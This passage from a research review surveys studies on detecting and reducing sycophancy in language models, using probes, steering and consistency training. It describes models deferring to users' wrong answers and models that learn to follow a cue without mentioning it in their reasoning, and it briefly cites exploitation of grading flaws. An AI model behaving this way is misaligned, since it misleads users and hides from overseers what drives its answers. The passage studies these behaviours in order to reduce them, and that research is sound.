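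| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure, % | Word accuracy after erasure, % | Word accuracy after random removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The model predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any erasure. A probe could read where phrases start quite well, but erasing this information did not reduce accuracy, so the final prediction step apparently did not depend on it. Erasing the broad part of speech reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Erasing grammatical relations cut accuracy to 7%, but this is weaker evidence that the model used them, because the procedure removed 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions and random removal was almost as destructive. Across six properties,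 Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much erasing it mattered, though six is a small sample.

Erasure has its own problem, because a probe may use features other than the one it is meant to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the intended feature is enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose we want to read a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, from a representation with an intended feature $z_p$ and an unrelated task feature $z_m$. In half of the examples, $(z_p, z_m) = (y, y)$, and in the other half it is $(3y, -y)$. The intended feature always has the same sign as $y$, so a probe that used it alone would never be wrong. Its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, would be 1. A probe that gives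 both features equal weight computes

$$\frac{z_p + z_m}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,y$$

for every example, so its margin is about 1.41. Standard training methods tend toward the widest margin, so they would choose the mixed probe. Erasing its direction would then damage the task feature and leave some of the intended feature behind.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the danger with an inference classifier trained only on examples without negation words, so it could not have learned to rely on negation. When they repeatedly erased negation from its representation, its accuracy fell to chance in every condition where negation correlated with the correct label in the data used for erasure. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier had been using negation. The random-direction control doesn't rule out this error, because random directions are less likely than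 the erased ones to carry information about the task.

The same argument weakens Elazar and Goldberg's conclusion about their tweet classifier. They inferred that its decisions probably depended on the author's race because a probe could detect race. Kumar and colleagues point out that the feature could be present but unused. They propose judging a classifier by its predictions instead, using its accuracy on examples where the feature points to the wrong answer. For an artificial dataset in which they could edit the feature directly, they also measured how much each edit changed the prediction. A user's stated opinion is easy to edit this way, unlike an author's race.

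### The same features with a different last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows that whether a probe can read a feature from a network is only loosely connected to whether the network relies on that feature. In one of the paper's tasks, a network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and 95% of the training photographs show the bird against the expected background. The network does badly on the exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues kept everything the network had learned except the last layer, which turns the final list of features into an answer. They trained a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious feature, here the background, did not predict the label. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

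| Task | Spurious feature | Original last layer, % | Retrained last layer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Hair colour | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Inference (MNLI) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Toxic comments | Groups mentioned | 55.6 | 70.1 |

The networks had learned the useful features but gave too much weight to the spurious ones. Even a network trained only on birds against their expected backgrounds correctly classified at least 94% of each kind of bird when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey.

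This is strong evidence against inferring a hidden bias from a successful probe. The original and retrained networks compute identical features up to the last layer, so a probe trained on those features would give the same results for both, even though one network fails on a quarter of the hardest examples and the other on 7%.

The same experiment can also support the view that decorrelation only hides sycophancy. Because the features did not change, putting the old last layer back would exactly restore the reliance on the background. If decorrelation works similarly on a language model, a small later change could bring the sycophancy back without the model learning anything new about users.

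However, any model that can report its user's opinion has the information it would need to defer to it, and a small change might make even a model that was never sycophantic do so. A relapse is therefore informative only in comparison with such a model.

Retraining the last layer isn't always enough, either. Image classifiers often rely more on an object's texture than its shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such network on images with altered textures, and the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network from scratch on those images gave 81.4%, so some shortcuts evidently involve the features themselves. In a chat model, the user's opinion can affect the answer through many layers, so replacing the readout at any one of them may not be enough.

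### Reading and steering sycophancy

A sycophancy probe can target the user's opinion, the falsehood of the user's claim, or the model's decision to give way. The decision is closest to what we want to know, and Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) built probes for it in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked two small open-weight models questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, then challenged the answers with replies such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". The probes learned to distinguish cases where the model abandoned a correct answer from cases where it kept one.

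A probe on Gemma-3-4B's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was 99.6% accurate. Genadi and colleagues then used directions from probes on different components to steer the models away from sycophancy. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B, % | Llama-3.2-3B, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
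| Selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

Steering along the direction from the nearly perfect residual-stream probe did nothing useful in Gemma and worked no better than a random direction in Llama. Steering a few attention heads worked better, though the evidence for this is much stronger in Llama than in Gemma. If the test had 164 questions, which fits the published percentages, Llama's reversals fell from 44 to 21 and Gemma's only from 35 to 31.

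The probes may also be accurate simply because they detect a concession that the model has already begun to make. The attention heads with the most accurate probes attended strongly to the user's objection and to the model's own apology, such as "You are absolutely right", and a probe that reads activations from this part of the conversation could be picking up the concession there. That would help a monitor flag the reply, but we would learn little from it about what made the model concede.

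These probes are hard to train after successful fine-tuning, because a model that rarely gives in to the user's opinion provides few examples of doing so. Researchers can train the probe on the original model and apply it to the fine-tuned one, but fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents the behaviour. If the probe stops responding, the model may have lost the tendency or may just represent it differently.

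### Why honest agreement belongs among the negative examples

Genadi and colleagues did not train their probes to distinguish bad concessions from good ones. In 11% of Gemma's conversations, the user's doubt led the model to correct a wrong answer, but the training examples did not include these cases. A probe that detects any concession would therefore do well on their data.

The same confusion can arise when the user states an opinion first. If every sycophantic example agrees with the user and every other example disagrees, a probe can score perfectly just by detecting agreement. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this in Llama-3.1-8B using data from Vennemeyer and colleagues. In that data, a professor might assert that Bishkek is in Germany and ask what the model believes. Agreeing with a false claim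 counts as sycophantic. The negative examples include corrections of false claims, but 29% of them are honest agreement with true claims.

Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on new examples from the same subjects and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was absent from its training. Those scores are less impressive than they look. An AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A probe that detected only agreement would always rank a sycophantic reply above a correction, and would tie when the negative example was an honest agreement. Its score would be

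$$0.71 \times 1 + 0.29 \times 0.5 = 0.855$$

The score on arithmetic is barely higher. An overall score of 0.976 on familiar subjects means that the probe separates sycophantic from honest agreement, the comparison that matters, with an AUROC of at least about 0.92. The score of 0.879 on arithmetic requires only about 0.58. Both minimums are for a probe that separates sycophantic replies from corrections perfectly, and they assume that honest agreements make up 29% of the negative examples in each test. So the probe must detect something beyond agreement on familiar subjects, but it may detect little more than agreement on arithmetic.

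Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that their probes may partly detect repetition of the user's words, and that they did not measure this separately. Including honest agreement in the training data discourages this shortcut, but the overall score can still hide it.

### A probe that recognised the question

A probe can also predict sycophancy by detecting which question the user asked. In *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, haliseker tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on 52 moral dilemmas. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer, then the user took the opposite side and asked again. A probe on the model's activations predicted whether the model would change its answer with an AUROC of 0.788, but predicting from the dilemma alone gave 0.783. The models changed their answers every time on some dilemmas and never on others, so a probe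 could do well by identifying the dilemma and predicting its usual outcome.

To remove this confound, haliseker subtracted the average activation for each dilemma, leaving only the differences between repeated attempts at the same dilemma. The AUROC of linear probes fell to 0.54, close to chance. More flexible probes reached 0.672 on dilemmas they had not been trained on. In a separate comparison, AUROC rose from 0.571 at the end of the prompt to 0.702 at the end of the chain of thought, which suggests that the outcome is partly determined while the model is reasoning.

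The near-chance result doesn't show that the models lack an internal state related to sycophancy. Repeated attempts at the same dilemma have almost identical activations before the reasoning begins and then diverge through random sampling, so there may be almost nothing for a probe to read at that stage. Subtracting the average also removes real differences between dilemmas. The models gave way most often where their first answers had been inconsistent, so the original probe may have detected uncertainty, a plausible cause of giving way, as well as the identity of the dilemma. Testing the original probe on dilemmas it hadn't seen would help separate these explanations, because it could no longer rely on how often the model had changed its answer to each one.

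## Whether resistance carries over to cues the training left out

Testing a model on a held-out cue, a kind that never appeared in its training, is a more direct way to find out how it will behave than probing its activations. If a model that learned to resist "I think the answer is B" also resists a misleading argument or a planted earlier answer, its resistance can't depend entirely on recognising that kind of remark. Most of the evidence comes from consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it does to the same prompt without it.

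### Matching answers and matching activations

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the first of these methods, known as BCT. Let $x$ be a question and $\tilde{x}$ the same question with a cue added. The original model answers $x$, and fine-tuning then makes that answer, $y$, more likely in response to $\tilde{x}$ by minimising

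$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the model in training gives to $y$. Nobody has to supply the correct answer. The cue favours an option chosen at random, so it carries no information about the target, as in decorrelation. Unlike Wei and colleagues' filtered data, BCT also uses questions that the model gets wrong, and there it trains the model to stick to its own mistake.

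Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed matching the model's activations instead. Their method, ACT, minimises

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\left\| h_{\theta,\ell,t}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x) \right\|^2$$

Here $h_{\theta,\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of the model in training, and $\theta_0$ marks the frozen original. The average covers only the text both prompts share at the end, because matching every token made training unstable. This shared text includes the whole question if the cue comes first, but almost nothing if the cue comes last.

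The idea for ACT came from a patching experiment. When Irpan and colleagues replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations on the prompt with those from the version without a cue, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. ACT is meant to train the model to do this without patching.

A later variant, attention consistency training (AttCT), matches how each attention head spreads its attention over the earlier tokens (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*). Another, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning to train the model to pick the cued option as often with the cue as without it (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*).

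Irpan and colleagues trained five models on science and reasoning questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
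| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on MMLU without a cue changed by between −2.5 and +1.9 points. Keeping the change this small depended heavily on using the model's own answers as targets. When Irpan and colleagues instead fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

These tests use new questions but a cue the model saw in training. The user is wrong every time in both training and testing, so a model that always rejected the user's suggestion would do well.

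The model's own answers can also be a poor guide. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to models they had trained to misbehave. They made some models sycophantic by fine-tuning them to confirm users' correct arithmetic, after which the models also confirmed wrong arithmetic. Depending on the method, only 12–42% of runs on these sycophantic models reduced sycophancy. The same methods usually reduced other kinds of misbehaviour, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, so the result depends on both the starting model and the behaviour.

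### One trained cue and eight others

Chua and colleagues tested transfer to new cues by training GPT-3.5 only on prompts with suggested answers, then measuring nine biases, eight of them new, on new question sets. For most biases, the score is how much more often the model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt favours it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order biases, it is how often the model changes its answer. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same kind of answers with no cue in the prompts.

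| Bias | Before, % | Control, % | BCT, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square beside the "correct" option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Bets judged by how they turned out | 34 | 33 | 25 |
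| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight new biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) cut the trained bias by 86% and biases left out of training by 37% on average. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers, the control, lowered the average score on the left-out biases from 43% to 38%, which accounts for about a third of BCT's improvement on them.

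The most interesting result is that BCT helped with "Are you sure?", which names no option and pushes the model to change its answer, whereas the training cue pushes it toward a particular one. A filter for phrases like "I think the answer is B" would not stop that question. But BCT barely helped against arguments and did not reduce the bias from the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that an argument leads the model to copy flawed reasoning, and that the order of the options involves no text for the model to ignore.

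The variety of the training prompts also mattered. Chua and colleagues used dozens of paraphrases of the suggestion and put it in different parts of the prompt. When they used a single phrasing, the average reduction on new biases was 20% instead of 37%.

### Four methods on the same questions

The studies that introduced these methods used different data and models, so their results are hard to compare. Some evidence also suggests that the methods work differently inside the model. Irpan and colleagues found that activations with and without the cue moved further apart during BCT, while ACT brought them together without much reducing the BCT loss. Gautam and colleagues concluded that ACT and AttCT act through one shared pathway and that BCT learns a separate direction. If so, the methods might transfer differently to new cues.

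Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran all four methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggestion. The suggestion was correct in 239 of them. They wrote down 27 predictions before running the relevant experiments, and 14 held.

They tested the models on 465 new questions, using the trained cue and five held-out ones: a planted earlier answer, an irrelevant fact, a mislabelled worked example, an argument for a wrong option, and the black squares. For questions that the model answers correctly without a cue, the table gives the percentage on which a cue for a wrong option made the model choose that option.

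| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, held-out cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, held-out cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Every method worked on the trained cue, but most of the benefit disappeared on cues left out of training. BCT also did some harm that the averages don't show. It made both models more likely to follow an argument for a wrong option, raising the rate from 73.7% to 82.3% in Gemma and from 50.9% to 74.3% in Llama. Chua and colleagues also found that arguments were a weak point.

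RMCT transferred best, though its lead on Gemma was partly due to a preference for one answer letter. After RMCT training, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours one letter will seem to resist cues for the others. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by giving the original model roughly the same letter preference. RMCT's advantage over BCT on held-out cues then almost disappeared in Gemma but remained large in Llama.

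The control, which fine-tuned each model on its own answers without cues, had opposite effects on Gemma and Llama. It reduced how often Gemma followed the trained cue by two-thirds as much as BCT did. But it made Llama follow both trained and held-out cues more often than before, which is consistent with Africa and Mani's warning that training on a model's own answers is not neutral.

Some earlier reports of near-perfect transfer did not measure transfer to new cues. Gautam and colleagues reported that AttCT removed about 98% of the effect of suggestions on a "held-out" test. Gupta and colleagues found from the code that the test used new questions but the same cue templates as the training data. With the original training data, AttCT reduced Llama's bias on this test from 18.3 points to 0.5. When Gupta and colleagues trained Llama on their own questions, which don't contain those exact templates,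 the bias fell only to 6.2 points.

### Why the position of the cue matters

Gupta and colleagues also tested a user's suggestion before the question, as in training, just before the answer options, just after them, and at the end of the prompt. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced wrong-cue following at each position. A negative number means that training increased it.

| | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of prompt |
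|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

ACT and AttCT lost nearly all of their resistance when the same cue sentence was placed after the answer options instead of before them. The greater initial strength of cues near the end doesn't explain the difference. Among cues that the original model followed at similar rates, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after. Phrasing mattered much less. When the cue came before the options, most of the trained models resisted three new wordings about as well as three from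 the training family. RMCT on Llama held up best against cues placed after the options, but RMCT's apparent advantage on Gemma again came mostly from the preference for "D".

One possible reason is that each token's activations can depend only on the tokens before it. A suggestion at the start can alter how the model processes the question and every option, and ACT and AttCT train the model to prevent this. A suggestion after the options can affect the answer only through the few tokens that follow it, and the training prompts did little to train the model to block a cue there.

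This behaviour resembles that of the gated model described earlier. But if the explanation above is right, no component has to recognise the training format, because the training blocked only the routes that its own prompts used.

More varied training helped, as expected. Gupta and colleagues retrained both models with BCT, placing each suggestion at one of the four positions at random. For suggestions at the end of the prompt, the reduction rose from 18% to 93% in Gemma, and in Llama a 21% increase became a 55% reduction. The rate of following the five held-out cues also fell, to 29.2% in Gemma and 34.5% in Llama. But in Llama, the reduction for suggestions before the question dropped from 72% to 38%, apparently because the same amount of training was spread over more positions.

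### Right and wrong suggestions lose influence together

A model that resists more kinds of cue may also ignore more users who are right. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. Before BCT, Gemma followed 62% of correct suggestions and 57% of wrong ones. After BCT, it followed 6% of correct suggestions and 5% of wrong ones. Across both models and all four methods, the drop for correct suggestions and the drop for wrong ones differed by at most seven percentage points.

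All these methods reach their lowest training loss when the cue has no effect, so some decline of this kind was predictable. BCT even trains the model to reject good advice. In 144 of the 239 training questions where the user was right, the target was Gemma's own answer, which disagreed with the user.

Gupta and colleagues tried two changes to the targets. In one, they chose targets as if users were right 80% of the time. In the other, they used the correct labels to replace Gemma's mistakes when the user was right, and discarded its other mistakes. The table compares how much less Gemma followed each kind of suggestion, averaged over all four positions.

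| Targets | Fall for correct suggestions, points | Fall for wrong suggestions, points |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers (BCT) | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| As if users were right 80% of the time | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| Corrected with the labels | 24.3 | 22.9 |

Both changes mostly weakened the training. They preserved some trust in correct users by preserving some trust in mistaken ones.

Models may not be able to pass the test on identical questions. A bare "I think the answer is B" reads the same whether or not B is correct, so a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling the two cases apart. The comparison in the table is fairer. It uses correct suggestions on questions the model gets wrong and wrong suggestions on questions it gets right, so a model could do well by keeping its answer when it is confident and accepting the suggestion when it isn't, but none of the methods taught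 models to do this.

### The same heads still carry the cue

Resistance carried over only weakly to held-out cues, which suggests that training did not disable the attention heads that Gupta and colleagues had earlier found to carry several kinds of cue to the answer. Patching experiments support this. Resetting these heads' outputs at the answer position to their values without the cue corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. In the original models, these heads accounted for 82% of the errors caused by cues in Gemma and 65% in Llama.

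Most of the remaining errors involve held-out cues. On the trained cue alone, patching corrected 72–97% of the errors, but some of these percentages are based on very small samples, with only five errors for Llama after RMCT.

To find out which layers produced the resistance, the researchers copied attention weights from a trained model into the original one, a block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced about half to three-quarters of the corrected answers, while copying the block after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to reduce what reaches the circuit, and probably do little to cancel its output afterwards. BCT looked similar in Gemma, but in Llama copying the later layers reproduced a quarter of its corrections.

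To see whether further training would restore the cue's influence, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned every model for 125 steps on ordinary instructions with no cues. The table shows how often the models then followed the trained cue to a wrong answer.

| | Gemma before, % | Gemma after, % | Llama before, % | Llama after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0 | 58.9 | 55.5 | 69.9 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 18.5 | 35.0 | 49.2 |
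| ACT | 24.1 | 33.0 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 42.7 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 19.2 |

The original models, in the first row, also became more sycophantic by a similar number of points, so the increase in the trained models isn't a clear relapse. The largest excess over the original models' increase was in Llama after ACT. It was 16% of the original improvement, which is within the variation between training runs. The conclusion depends somewhat on the scale. In log-odds, sycophancy rose two to three times as much in RMCT's models as in the originals, because a rise from 4% to 19% is proportionally much larger than one from 56% to 70%.

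This comparison is limited to two small models that answer with a single letter, whereas Chua and colleagues and Imran and colleagues designed their methods for models that reason first. All training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them, so full fine-tuning might change the circuit more. Differences between methods may also partly reflect their settings, because the researchers kept each method's usual ones. For example, Gemma followed held-out cues 42.1% of the time after standard BCT, but 19.3% after a version with a higher learning rate and a loss that covered only the response. The analyses comparing correct with wrong suggestions were exploratory, except for the test of the prediction that training would reduce the influence of correct ones.

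### Following a cue without mentioning it

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that the user's opinion influenced its answer. BCT may remove this evidence. Its target responses come from prompts without a cue, so they never mention one, and the loss penalises any response that does. A model could learn to leave the cue out of its reasoning while still following it, which Imran and colleagues call obfuscation.

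RMCT avoids this direct penalty because its reward depends only on the final answer. Let $p$ be the share of sampled responses that choose the cued option when the cue is present, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share when it is absent. Each response to the prompt with the cue earns

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response chooses the cued option and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model chooses that option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue earns $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and one that doesn't earns $0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.14$. Training pushes the two rates together, and the reasoning can mention the cue or not.

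Imran and colleagues used either BCT or RMCT to train Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to resist arguments for a wrong option. They then tested the models on much harder questions, using that cue and five others left out of training. Both methods reduced the influence of the trained cue, BCT more than RMCT. On the held-out cues, the two methods did equally well in Llama. In GPT-OSS, RMCT reduced the average influence of those cues and BCT didn't, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted in its earlier turn.

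To measure obfuscation, they took only the questions where adding the cue switched the answer to the cued option, and counted how often the response contained text that would make no sense without the cue. BCT substantially lowered this rate in both models, on the trained cue and on average across the held-out ones. A control trained on the same kind of answers without cues barely changed the rate. RMCT did not significantly lower it on any held-out cue, but did lower it on the trained cue in GPT-OSS.

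Chance probably doesn't explain the whole fall in mentions of the cue after BCT. Imran and colleagues sampled one response with the cue and one without, so some answers will have switched by chance, and a response needn't mention a cue that played no part. As training weakens the cue, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, so the rate of mentions should fall even if the model still mentions the cue as often when it does affect the answer. However, in Llama, RMCT weakened the held-out cues as much as BCT did, and mentions didn't fall significantly. In GPT-OSS, mentions fell after BCT even though the held-out cues kept their influence on average.

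BCT causes little loss of disclosure in models that rarely mention cues anyway. When Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that agreed with a cue, they found mentions for only two of their nine biases. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the relevant cases before BCT and in none afterwards. In models that do report what influenced them, visible deference could fall more than actual deference after BCT. Comparing final answers with and without the cue avoids this problem.

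### From wrong answers to opinions and praise

All of the cues so far push the model toward a wrong answer to a factual question. Sycophancy also includes flattery and agreement on matters of opinion. Training on factual cues would be more likely to reduce these if they shared a mechanism with agreement on factual questions.

Praise seems to be largely separate from agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose steering experiments separated sycophantic from honest agreement, also found a direction for praise such as "You are fantastic". In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between this direction and the direction for either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Steering along the praise direction changed the rate of praise about 22 times as much as it changed the rate of either kind of agreement in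 Qwen3-30B, and about 37 times as much in Llama-3.1-8B.

The separation between praise and agreement may come partly from how the data was made. Vennemeyer and colleagues created the examples of praise by adding a compliment before an answer, whether or not the answer agreed with the user. Their praise direction may therefore detect complimentary phrases more than a disposition to please. Still, their result gives no reason to expect that a model trained to reject wrong answers will stop calling users' questions brilliant.

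Agreement with opinions is closer to factual agreement, but how close depends on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two kinds of conversation. In one, the model corrects a false claim, then concedes when the user objects. In the other, it stays neutral about the user's opinion, then adopts it under the same pressure. They trained probes to recognise each kind of concession and tested each probe on both kinds.

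| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC, Gemma-3-12B | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual concessions | Factual concessions | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual concessions | Opinion concessions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion concessions | Opinion concessions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion concessions | Factual concessions | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Steering led to the same conclusion. The directions for opinion and factual concessions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, steering along the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion concessions by 59 percentage points, compared with 19 for the factual direction. Baez and colleagues caution that unnoticed differences between their two sets of conversations could make the representations look more distinct than they are.

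Gupta and colleagues tested transfer more directly by giving some of their trained models an older set of questions from Anthropic that measures how often a model repeats the user's stated views. ACT and AttCT had halved how often Gemma followed wrong suggestions, but they left its score on these questions at 84% and 85%, compared with 85% originally. Either method lowered Llama's score only from 94% to 91%. BCT lowered Llama's score to 88% and Gemma's to 47%, but the result for Gemma is hard to trust. It comes from a single training run that also cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 60% to 51%, and three other learning rates gave scores of 66%, 81% and 73%.

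## Whether the attention heads that carry a user's opinion survive training

After consistency training, the attention heads that had carried cues to the answer still caused most of the remaining errors. Pandey's broader claim, that alignment training only masks the circuit behind sycophancy, depends on whether the surviving heads carry the user's answer to the point where the model chooses its own or signal that the user is wrong.

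### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey compared two tasks. In the first, a user suggests an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the second, the model judges whether a bare statement is true or false. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much the average output at the end of the prompt differed between wrong and right users in the first task, and between false and true statements in the second, then ranked the heads by that difference in each task. The tasks used different trivia questions, so shared content can't explain any match between the rankings.

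The rankings matched closely. Of the top 15 heads for one task in Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 were also in the top 15 for the other task; chance would produce about one. Across twelve open-weight models from five companies, the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads. When Pandey replaced the true/false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma fell to 5 of 15. Genadi and colleagues found only limited overlap between the directions for sycophancy and truth, which Pandey attributes to differences in prompt wording.

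Qwen3-8B is probably the best evidence for Pandey's view that sycophantic models internally represent the user's error. It agreed with every mistaken user in one test, yet a probe trained on its activations to distinguish mistaken users from correct ones also distinguished false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85.

However, the ranking compares cases where the user is wrong with cases where the user is right, regardless of whether the model's reply is sycophantic or honest. A head that responds to false claims would rank high on both lists even in a model that had never been sycophantic, so the overlap doesn't identify the heads that cause agreement.

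Pandey tested the function of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B more directly, by setting their outputs to zero. Agreement with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true/false statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). The simplest explanation is that these heads help keep the model from agreeing with mistaken users, and that other components can replace them when the model only has to judge whether a statement is true.

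The effect isn't consistent across models. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Accuracy on statements stayed at 50%, which is what guessing would give, so we can't conclude that the model's factual judgement was unharmed. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages had no clear effect. Pandey suggests that larger models have redundant pathways.

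### What stayed when sycophancy fell

Meta built Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B from the same base weights but changed the post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Pandey used the pair as a natural experiment. The last row of the table shows the results after Pandey removed one direction from the activations. That direction is the average difference between activations on prompts where the user is wrong and prompts where the user is right.

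| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with mistaken users | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads in the top 72 for both tasks | 57 | 51 |
| Rise in sycophancy after removing the direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Pandey takes the last two rows as evidence that the new training masked the circuit and even made it more accessible. But removing this direction takes away some of the model's information about whether the user is wrong. A larger rise in sycophancy therefore suggests that Llama-3.3 relies more on that information to correct people, as a more honest model should. If the direction had carried a suppressed tendency to agree, removing it should have made the model less sycophantic. Even after the removal, Llama-3.3 agreed with only about 30% of mistaken users, fewer than the unaltered Llama-3.1 did.

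The head counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. They measure the overlap between two tasks within each model, so they don't show that the 51 heads in the newer model were among the 57 in the older one. Pandey also compared Mistral-7B with Zephyr-7B, which was made from it with DPO. Sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the correlation between the two head rankings only went from 0.846 to 0.848. The overlap between the tasks barely changed whether sycophancy fell tenfold or more than tripled, so it probably doesn't measure a model's tendency to be sycophantic.

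Pandey then trained two models against sycophancy directly, using DPO on 1,000 preference pairs. Each trivia question appeared in one prompt where the user was wrong and the preferred response corrected them, and in another where the user was right and the preferred response agreed. This makes the user's opinion uninformative, as in Wei and colleagues' recipe. As a control, Pandey trained another copy of each model on the same prompts with the preferred and rejected responses randomly shuffled. The probe in the table learned to distinguish wrong users from right ones, and its AUROC measures how well it then distinguished false statements from true ones.

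| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy before training | 28% | 52% |
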